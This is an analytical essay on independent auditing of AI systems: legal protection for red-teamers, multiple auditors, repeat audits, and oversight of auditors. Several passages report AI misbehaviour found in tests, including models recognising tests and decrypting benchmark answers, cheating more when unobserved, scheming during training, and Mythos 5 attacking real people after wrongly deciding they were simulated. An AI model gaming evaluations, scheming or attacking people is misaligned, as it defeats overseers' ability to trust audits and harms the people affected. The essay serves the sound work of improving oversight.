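Outsiders who test a commercial model without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, because serious tests often break the company's terms of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies promise not to penalise good-faith research, even when it exposes them to criticism, and that researchers promise in return to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

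US law protects only part of this work. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, says this policy doesn't necessarily extend to all AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office confirmed the gap but granted no exemption. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills contained a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

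HackerOne introduced a voluntary alternative in January 2026. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that participating companies promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. OpenAI has its own network of outside testers, but it selects the members and decides which of them to use.

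A law would protect researchers even from companies that refuse to make such promises. To stop attackers from posing as researchers, it would need conditions, such as requiring researchers to report what they find and take only the data the test requires. Legal protection would widen the pool of auditors at little expense, but it wouldn't give them access to a model's internals.

### Costs and remedies

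A developer that hires several auditors can choose to publicise the most favourable opinion. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting its audit results and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. To guard against selective reporting, a developer could announce audits in advance, let every auditor publish its report, and list all the reports together, along with any audits it cancelled.

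Auditors may also duplicate one another's work, even though they already have too much to do, according to the headline of Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). But some overlap is useful because it helps auditors estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

In the earlier example, two similar auditors would find 50 flaws each, with about 36 in common. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 36, or about 70. Together they have found 64, so about six seem to remain. In fact 36 remain, because there are another 30 that neither auditor can detect. The estimate is therefore more accurate when the auditors differ in which flaws they can find.

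Using several auditors can also make it unclear who is responsible for what. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI systems made from several components. More than half of the documents didn't specify an auditor's role, and more than two-thirds spread responsibility over several parties. If the audits miss a serious flaw, each team can say it thought another was looking for it.

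A lead auditor could prevent this by keeping a public list of the claims that shows which team is responsible for each one and which ones nobody is testing. The lead shouldn't be able to edit or block the other teams' reports, because the developer would then need to influence only one organisation, as with a single auditor.

Each added team also increases the risk of a leak. If every team has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one among five teams is almost 10%. Supervised work on the company's own machines reduces this risk, as does giving each team only the secrets its task requires.

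### A few embedded teams or many outsiders

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with more independence but less access. The earlier arithmetic helps to compare these arrangements. All outside auditors miss whatever a model's outputs don't reveal, so even a thousand of them could not find out what an unreleased model did inside the company last week.

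Embedded teams can investigate that, but there will only ever be a few, and they depend on the company's invitation. They are also unlikely to think of every way millions of people will use a product. Outsiders can test the product in dozens of languages and professions, and they can publish without the company's permission.

For dangers inside the company, it makes sense to start with at least two embedded teams that use different methods and each examine the few claims that would matter most if false. At least one team should come from outside the small professional circle that supplies most evaluators. For harms to the public, money would probably achieve more if spent on legally protected outsiders.

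Bogen recommends that more and less independent assessors share their findings with each other. If outsiders discovered that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in Portuguese, for example, an embedded team could search the company's logs to see how often this had happened and whether anyone there already knew.

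## Repeating audits as systems change

An audit report describes a system as it was when it was tested, however many auditors examined it. Developers, users and attackers then change the conditions the findings depended on, so an accurate report can become misleading.

### Why audits go out of date

The most obvious reason to repeat an audit is a change to the model or to the tools and settings around it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year of testing, lists web search, links to other software and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as changes that may justify new tests. If auditors found that a chatbot couldn't help with a cyberattack because it knew nothing about recent software flaws, that finding would no longer be valid once the chatbot could search the web.

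People may also start to use the same system differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often four of OpenAI's models misbehaved in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during this time, which may explain part of the variation. Whatever the cause, a rate that auditors measured in the first week could be out of date by the tenth, even without a new model.

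Tests also become less useful as models improve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Once models get full marks on a test, auditors can't use it to tell whether the next model is slightly better or far better.

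Test questions and answers can also leak. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to it have appeared in academic papers and blog posts, which a model can come across while taking the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Leaked questions can also end up in later models' training data.

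Finally, attackers learn new methods, so an unchanged safeguard can become much weaker if someone publishes a new jailbreak the day after an audit. Old findings can also be too harsh if later models have better safeguards. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

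### Why testing only the finished model misses risks

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while the company uses the model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could miss scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A tendency to scheme might be visible in the model's reasoning partway through training but no longer visible in the finished model. Tests of the finished model would then miss it if the model judged well when to misbehave and people couldn't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it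 would do elsewhere. If either condition were false, testers could still find good evidence of scheming in the finished model.

Testing during training therefore helps only if scheming is easier to detect then than at the end. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain. It also says nobody has yet seen a model with stable, ambitious goals of this kind emerge outside experiments. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments, so it has a stake in the argument. The case for testing earlier doesn't depend on scheming, though, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

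Apollo describes three ways to examine a model throughout its development:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Auditors run the same tests on successive checkpoints and look for tendencies that rise and then disappear. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and hand over the transcripts, or it can let the auditors question each checkpoint directly. Direct access is more useful because auditors can follow up on a strange answer.
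- **Data inspections.** Auditors examine the training examples, the tasks and the rewards. A checkpoint test might show that a model deceives its graders in an invented scenario. Only the training records can show whether it did so in real training and earned rewards for it.
- **Process reviews.** The developer keeps a log of each problem it noticed during training and what it did in response, and shares this log with the auditors.

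Process reviews address a problem that the other two methods could miss. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning in a checkpoint, adds some training examples with more reassuring reasoning, and carries on. Doing this once may be sensible, but a developer that does it fifty times may have selected a model whose reasoning looks harmless but which may still be harmful. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much such correction is too much.

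Apollo suggests protecting trade secrets during data inspections by starting with an old training run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Developers could run the fixed checkpoint tests now. The pilot at OpenAI should give Apollo some material for all three methods.

### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass every audit and then misbehave in real use.

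Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 99–100% of the transcripts from six kinds of ordinary test as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations, relying largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in about 27% of transcripts from tests for scheming and in 0.02% of real conversations.

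Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested.

On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. One of its findings came from pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of episodes (complete runs) of one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently.

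As calculated earlier, auditors who see no failures in 300 trials can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. But suppose, as a worst case, that the model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and that this happens in 96% of trials. Then only 12 of the 300 trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound rises to about 22%. Running more trials of the same kind lowers the bound slowly, since only one in 25 provides this evidence.

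#### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for.

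Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, then changed what they told the models. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Performance rose substantially when the agents were told the test's true purpose and fell when they were given a false one.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task, and the author calls the work very tentative. The two results may be consistent, since mentioning a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" strongly hints at the purpose of the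 test.

In its own audits, Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect its choices. It used tools that read the model's internal activity and had an AI judge score each transcript. The judge connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

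This gap has already led Anthropic and AISI to disagree. Both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. If auditors can't separate these explanations, an improvement from one audit to the next may not mean that the model has become safer.

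#### How auditors can respond

Auditors can make their tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off before a reply and had the new model write that reply. GPT-5.2 classified only about 5% of the resulting conversations as tests, the same share as for real conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed noticeably after release. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

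Outside auditors rarely have a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023–24, were off by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The method greatly underestimated one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2. It can also miss rare failures, since a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

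A second response is to measure the effect of awareness directly by running the same task with and without a statement of its purpose, as peralice did, and reporting both results. If the two differ widely, the better score is weak evidence of how the system behaves in real use. Auditors can also compare their results with the company's logs after release. OpenAI has started to track this difference.

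Deeper access helps auditors when their tests are not realistic enough. Apollo Research argues that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a reason for external evaluators to ask for white-box access. Training records and internal logs also help because they show what the model did outside the auditors' tests.

Auditors should not dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought the situation was unreal. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack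 would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Good behaviour is still weak evidence when the model suspects a test, so evaluation awareness weakens favourable findings more than unfavourable ones.

### A procedure for staying current

Repeating the whole audit every month would be wasteful, because most of a company doesn't change that fast. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, review major changes when they happen, and use automated tools to monitor anything that can change overnight. The two highest assurance levels already assume continuous monitoring.

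Auditors record what each finding depends on: the model version, its tools and permissions, the kind of users, and the best attack methods the auditors knew of. When one of these later changes, the record shows which findings the change affects.

**The events that reopen an audit should be agreed in advance.** AISI suggests retesting when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, when the developer makes a significant change to the system, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out abilities or get past safeguards. The table adds events within the company.

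| Event | What to check first |
| --- | --- |
| The developer retrains the model or starts using a new one internally | Dangerous abilities, alignment and training records |
| The system gains a tool or wider permissions | What it can do with them, and whether monitoring covers them |
| A new group of people starts to use it | How often it fails in that kind of use |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak or better software for running agents | Safeguards and abilities, even though the company changed nothing |
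| A serious incident occurs | The claim that the incident contradicts, and others that rest on the same evidence |
| Different people take charge of release decisions | Decision records and interviews with staff |

The developer has to report these events because outsiders can't see most of them. Auditors with access to the developer's change logs could check that it reported them all.

When a system changes, auditors can retest the conclusions that the change might affect and check a sample of the rest. Suppose an audit reached twelve conclusions about a chatbot, and the developer then lets the chatbot send email. Four of the conclusions assumed that it couldn't send messages, so the auditors test those again. They also rerun a random sample of the tests behind the other eight. If the sample gives different results, the change has affected more than expected, and the auditors widen the audit.

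**Auditors should monitor systems continuously and expect false alarms.** Automated checks can show when a model starts to answer differently or someone changes a setting. If a weekly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 41% chance of at least one in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before any verdict. AISI has tried a three-tier system like this. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including the report. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a very worrying one to several weeks with outside experts. AISI says it is an open question how often the quick tests miss something that the slower ones would find, so auditors should sometimes run the slower ones even without an alarm.

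Each audit finding should have an expiry date, and should lapse earlier if one of its conditions no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that lists each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker could also mark each conclusion as current, under review or expired, so that people would notice if a company kept advertising an old one.

Auditors should retire a test when most models get nearly full marks, when its answers have leaked or when models nearly always recognise it. Before dropping it, they should run it and its replacement on the same model so they can compare this year's results with last year's. To make new tests last longer, Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on the questions. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings of text among the questions and check later whether a model has learned them.

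Incidents are a good source of new tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, then wrote tests based on those failures. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. However, such tests can only cover failures similar to those that have already happened.

### How long a finding lasts

Auditors can estimate an expiry date when a finding depends on how far a model's ability is from a dangerous level. Suppose they measure an ability by the length of task that a model can complete. The danger level is a task four times as long as the best model can manage now, so there is a fourfold margin. If the ability doubles every d months and the margin is M, the margin lasts

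t = d × log₂ M

months. Assume that the ability doubles every four months. A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it lasts eight months. The time runs from the first measurement, because the developer keeps improving its models while the auditors work. If the audit takes four months, only four months remain when the report appears.

| Doubling time | Margin at first measurement | Margin lasts | Left after a four-month audit |
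| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 4× | 6 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 2× | 4 months | None |
| 4 months | 4× | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 8× | 12 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 4× | 12 months | 8 months |

In the four-month, fourfold case, a second four-month audit would have to start on the day the first report came out to avoid a gap. A one-month update could start as late as the beginning of the eighth month. A two-month argument about redactions would use up half of the remaining four months.

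The second row also shows what happens if the auditors underestimate the model. If they find a fourfold margin because they elicited only half of the model's ability, the true margin is twofold, and the finding expires on the day of publication.

The four-month doubling time is an assumption, and auditors should replace it with a measured rate for the ability they are testing. Even a good average can mislead, because progress comes in jumps. 凤凰网科技 reports that the hardest maths problems AISI's earlier test models could solve without written working would take a strong student about 6 minutes. The hardest that GPT-6 Astra could solve this way would take the same student about 40 minutes. At one doubling every four months, that increase would take 11 months. A jump that large in a single release would exceed a fourfold margin, so auditors should reopen a finding when a new model is released,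 even if the finding has not expired.

The calculation applies to a company's best current model. Once the company stops training a model, its weights stop improving, although better tools and prompts can still make the system more capable. A finding about an older product may therefore stay valid for longer.

### Objections to frequent audits

The simplest objection to repeating audits is cost. Four audits a year at the lowest assurance level would cost $1.2–2.4 million, by Brundage and colleagues' rough figures. A leading developer can easily afford this, but a small one may not be able to. The shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger constraint than money, since every repeat audit takes time they could spend on a company that nobody has examined yet. Partial audits and automated checks reduce both problems.

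Audits can also become a routine that people stop taking seriously. Engineers who answer the same forty questions every quarter will start pasting in their old answers, and auditors may do the same with their conclusions. Asking engineers only about changes would help, as would opening each report with the conclusions that differ from last time, which are probably the only part many readers will look at.

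Long-serving auditors know the developer well, but they may come to like the people they examine, and they have a reason not to find a flaw they missed last year. Replacing the whole team would lose its knowledge of the developer. The auditing organisation could instead replace about a third of the team each year, and a second organisation could repeat a sample of the team's tests.

Developers object most to delay. Tests of a final or near-final model hold up its release, and a competitor may launch first. Apollo replies that auditors can assess training while it is under way, so these assessments shouldn't slow releases. This is persuasive for most of the work, but a developer can still change the model in the last few days, so auditors also need to briefly check the version that customers will get. Emergency repairs need an exception, because waiting for an audit before closing a security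 hole would leave users exposed. Auditors should examine such repairs afterwards.

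## Who checks the auditors

An auditor who returns every quarter can make the same mistake each time. Auditors may be careless, badly trained or too friendly with a client, so if developers need checking, auditors do too. The regress problem is that the people who check the auditors can have the same failings, so they need checking as well, and so on without end.

The chain can be short, because a checker doesn't have to repeat all the work below it. If an inspector redoes a tenth of the auditors' work and a second body redoes a tenth of the inspector's, the two extra layers add only 11% to the cost of the original audits. The chain can also end with public scrutiny. If the inspector publishes its findings, auditors, journalists and academics can look for errors in them, even though they have no authority over the inspector.

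Extra layers of oversight help only if the organizations in them have different interests. If developers fund the auditor, the auditor's inspector and the body that oversees the inspector, adding a fourth organization that developers also fund would change very little.

### Five ways to check an auditor

Other professions rely on a mixture of methods:

- Accreditation, in which an outside body examines an auditor's staff, methods and conflict rules and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. This keeps out people who plainly can't do the work. It is weaker evidence that any particular report is right.
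- Published methods and peer review, which let other experts repeat an audit or criticise it. This is cheap, but it requires a detailed report and somebody willing to spend time on it.
- Back-checks like those in Gujarat, which test the auditor's actual work instead of its credentials.
- Liability for false assurance, which lets people who relied on a bad report sue the auditor. Lawsuits come after the harm, though, and the claimant usually has to show that the auditor was negligent and not just unlucky. The threat may also lead auditors to hedge every conclusion until it is useless.
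- Inspection by a public body that can choose finished audits, demand the working papers and punish the auditor. This is the strongest check on paper, but a government can weaken the inspector.

### How many audits to recheck

A simple model shows how these methods work together. A lenient report pays the auditor if

G > r × d × P

Here r is the share of audits that somebody rechecks, d is the chance that a recheck detects the fault, P is the penalty, and G is what the auditor gains from leniency, such as future contracts.

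Suppose leniency is worth $2 million to the auditor, a recheck detects the fault half the time, and the penalty is $10 million. The expected penalty is then $5 million times the share of audits rechecked, so it exceeds $2 million only if the inspector rechecks more than 40% of audits. That would be very expensive for audits that take months.

| Change | Share of audits to recheck |
| --- | --- |
| None | More than 40% |
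| The gain falls to $1 million | More than 20% |
| The chance of detection rises to 80% | More than 25% |
| The penalty rises to $20 million | More than 20% |
| All three | More than 6.25% |

The gain falls if developers can't choose their auditors. Detection improves if auditors must keep the transcripts and the developer must store the exact model the auditors tested. But 80% may be optimistic. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

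An auditor can't pay more than it has, which limits how much raising the penalty can help. If a small evaluator has only $3 million to lose, the share of audits that must be rechecked is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 3), or 133%, so even rechecking every audit would not deter it. Banning the people responsible from future audits might work better than a fine.

Large penalties also hurt honest auditors when a recheck is wrong. Suppose rechecks wrongly fault 10% of careful audits and correctly fault 50% of lenient ones. Leniency then raises the chance of punishment after a recheck by only 40 percentage points, so the share of audits that must be rechecked to deter it rises from 40% to 50%. With half of audits rechecked, careful auditors would lose an average of $500,000 per audit to mistaken penalties, and many would raise their prices or leave. Inspectors should therefore save the heaviest penalties for clear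 misconduct, such as inventing results or skipping a test that the report describes, and not impose them whenever two teams disagree.

The same formula applies to the people who do the rechecking. If the developer neither hires nor pays them, they gain less from leniency. Suppose leniency is worth $200,000 to them, and the chance of detection and the penalty have their original values. Then somebody needs to recheck just over 4% of their work. For 100 audits, that would mean 41 back-checks and two checks of those back-checks.

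The model covers only deliberate leniency. An auditor who overlooks a fault by mistake isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, and will need better methods or a colleague who tends to miss different faults.

### Financial auditing before and after Enron

Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A month later, Andersen announced that it had passed a peer review by its rival Deloitte. By the end of August 2002, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

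Andersen lost nearly everything, about as large a penalty as a firm can suffer, but the prospect of that loss didn't prevent the audit failure. One likely reason is that partners gained personally from keeping a valuable client happy, while the whole firm bore the risk.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects the auditors of public companies. The SEC, the US securities regulator, supervises the board. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the board must inspect audit firms every year if they have at least 100 public-company clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. By law, it must also publish a report on each inspection.

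The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table's figures are from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
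| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms often do worse. The PCAOB put the 2024 rate at 39% for all inspected firms and 61% for firms that it inspects every three years and that don't belong to a global network. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

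These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors choose most audits by risk and only some at random. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) also notes that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. Even so, inspectors find that many signed opinions lacked enough evidence, even though financial auditors have licences, professional exams and detailed standards, and can be sued. AI auditors have far fewer of these safeguards, so their work probably needs at least as much inspection.

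#### Better audits or a weaker inspector?

The Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% in one year is too large to plausibly be due to sampling. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the inspector may have become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it shed staff. An audit firm has 30 days to contest a draft report before the board and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. Both steps are confidential. The four firms' reports all had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, possibly because some firms had contested their findings. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14–17%.

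The post concedes that this is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. Ho and Flook write that preliminary findings had already pointed to an improvement in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. Better audits therefore probably explain part of the fall, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

Outsiders can't settle the question because the drafts are secret. The PCAOB could help by publishing how many findings its staff proposed and how many the board or the SEC removed. An inspector of AI auditors should publish both numbers from the start, since they would reveal very little about any client.

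The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm doesn't fix the problems. In March 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published further parts of one firm's report because the firm hadn't fixed them. The delay gives firms a strong incentive to improve. But clients who hire the firm in the meantime don't know about the weakness, and an AI developer might release several models in that time.

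#### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies are a less encouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year, but issuers still usually choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. In terms of the formula, Congress increased the checking but left most of the agencies' gain from leniency in place.

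Liability was slow to take effect. In 2015, about seven years after the 2008 financial crisis, Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings.

### What AI auditors said in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, the first broad survey of AI auditors, found few of these checks in the field. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations that did AI audits or closely related work. They interviewed ten leading practitioners and surveyed all the organisations, receiving 152 replies. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the United States.

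Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Although 82% of respondents thought that auditors should disclose at least their key findings, of the 43 who were asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Other experts therefore could not review most of the work.

The auditors whom several respondents named as the best in the field had all published at least one audit. Publishing may build trust, but it is also hard for respondents to think highly of audits they can't read.

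Accreditation of auditors ranked among the bottom three of 13 possible regulatory priorities, and 75 respondents put it last. The researchers acknowledged that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists, community groups and independent academics. But they also heard auditors complain that their peers lacked rigour, and they recommended that policymakers consider accreditation.

The survey predates ChatGPT, and many of the audits it discusses concerned narrow tools such as hiring software, but the concern it raises about shutting people out of auditing still applies. Lawmakers could address most of that concern by mandating accreditation only for audits required by law or contract, leaving everyone else free to test AI systems and publish what they find.

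### Certifying the certifiers

The most complete set of rules for AI auditors so far comes from the traditional certification industry. In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the firms that certify companies' "AI management systems". ISO (2025) defines an AI management system as the connected policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI.

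The chain has three main links:

1. A company sets up its management system according to another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.
2. A certification firm audits the company against that standard.
3. An accreditation body uses ISO/IEC 42006 to assess the certification firm.

Accreditation bodies in turn commonly evaluate one another, so this chain ends in a circle of peers.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers conflicts of interest, liability, technical competence, complaints and follow-up audits. It also has binding rules on how long an audit should take, which are useful because auditors can easily undercut competitors by spending less time on an audit.

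The certificate's main drawback is that it covers the management system, not the model. A company could keep an orderly register of risks and still train a model that deceives its testers. A certification firm good at reviewing procedures may have nobody who can fine-tune a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability.

#### Audit firms that want stricter rules

Some of the firms calling for rules on auditors would benefit from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House Accord for calling for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. A note above her article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

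Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. The argument is sound because adverse selection can affect auditors as well as developers.

The details of licensing rules could easily favour existing firms. If a licence required years of corporate assurance experience, established firms would get the work, and research groups that know far more about AI models might not qualify. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

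A practical exam would be harder to bias towards any one group. The licensing body could give applicants a model with planted flaws, as researchers do in auditing games, and see how many they find. Accountants, academics and start-ups could all pass it. The body would need to change the flaws often, and it would need separate exams for company records and interviews.

### Evaluators' rules and standards boards

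AEF-1, the Forum's standard, is an example of self-regulation. Evaluators helped write it, and each fills in its own checklist about conflicts of interest and access. This was quick to set up, and the published checklists let critics such as Bak-Coleman look for undisclosed ties. But no reader can make an evaluator change an answer.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing more standards can do harm, because competing standards create confusion and fixed tests soon become outdated. A fixed numerical limit also encourages developers to stop improving as soon as they meet it.

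They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the methods, with developers, regulators, auditors and the public involved. Financial accounting already has such bodies. Like Brundage and colleagues, they want audits to cover the whole company.

They recommend that auditors report any dangerous fault they find, even if the developer repairs it before the report appears. Otherwise the developer can use the audit as a debugging service, and the public never learns that the developer's own checks failed.

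A board like this would leave part of the regress problem unsolved, because it could tell auditors what a good audit involves, but someone else would have to check whether they did one. It could also be slow, or fall under the influence of the companies with the most staff to send to its meetings. Manheim and colleagues themselves warn of such capture in drug regulation.

The largest developers may create their own standards body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing one before Amodei called for coordination in September 2026, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Their engineers know which tests are practical, and the companies could adopt shared rules without waiting for a law. But if they controlled the body, they would decide how demanding their own audits should be. It would be more credible if developers could advise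 on the rules but not vote on them.

### State-licensed verifiers

Several American states are trying to separate these roles by law, so that one organisation builds an AI system, another tests it and a third sets the standard. The testers are called independent verification organisations. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted this model for two years and describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

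California went furthest on 9 September 2026, when its governor signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for these organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law as voluntary. It takes effect on 1 January and requires verifiers to have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. California is due to certify them by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

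An early version of the bill would have weakened one of the other checks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), that version gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harms caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. McNerney's office lists no such immunity among the final law's main provisions.

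Other governments are moving more cautiously. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study of the idea. Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. At the federal level, two legislators have published a draft "Great American AI Act". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations, which large frontier developers would hire for audits.

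Licensing lets the state punish a verifier severely by revoking its licence. But verifiers gain just as much from leniency if developers still choose which one to hire, as the word "retain" in the federal draft suggests they would. It would be better for the state to assign a verifier to each developer.

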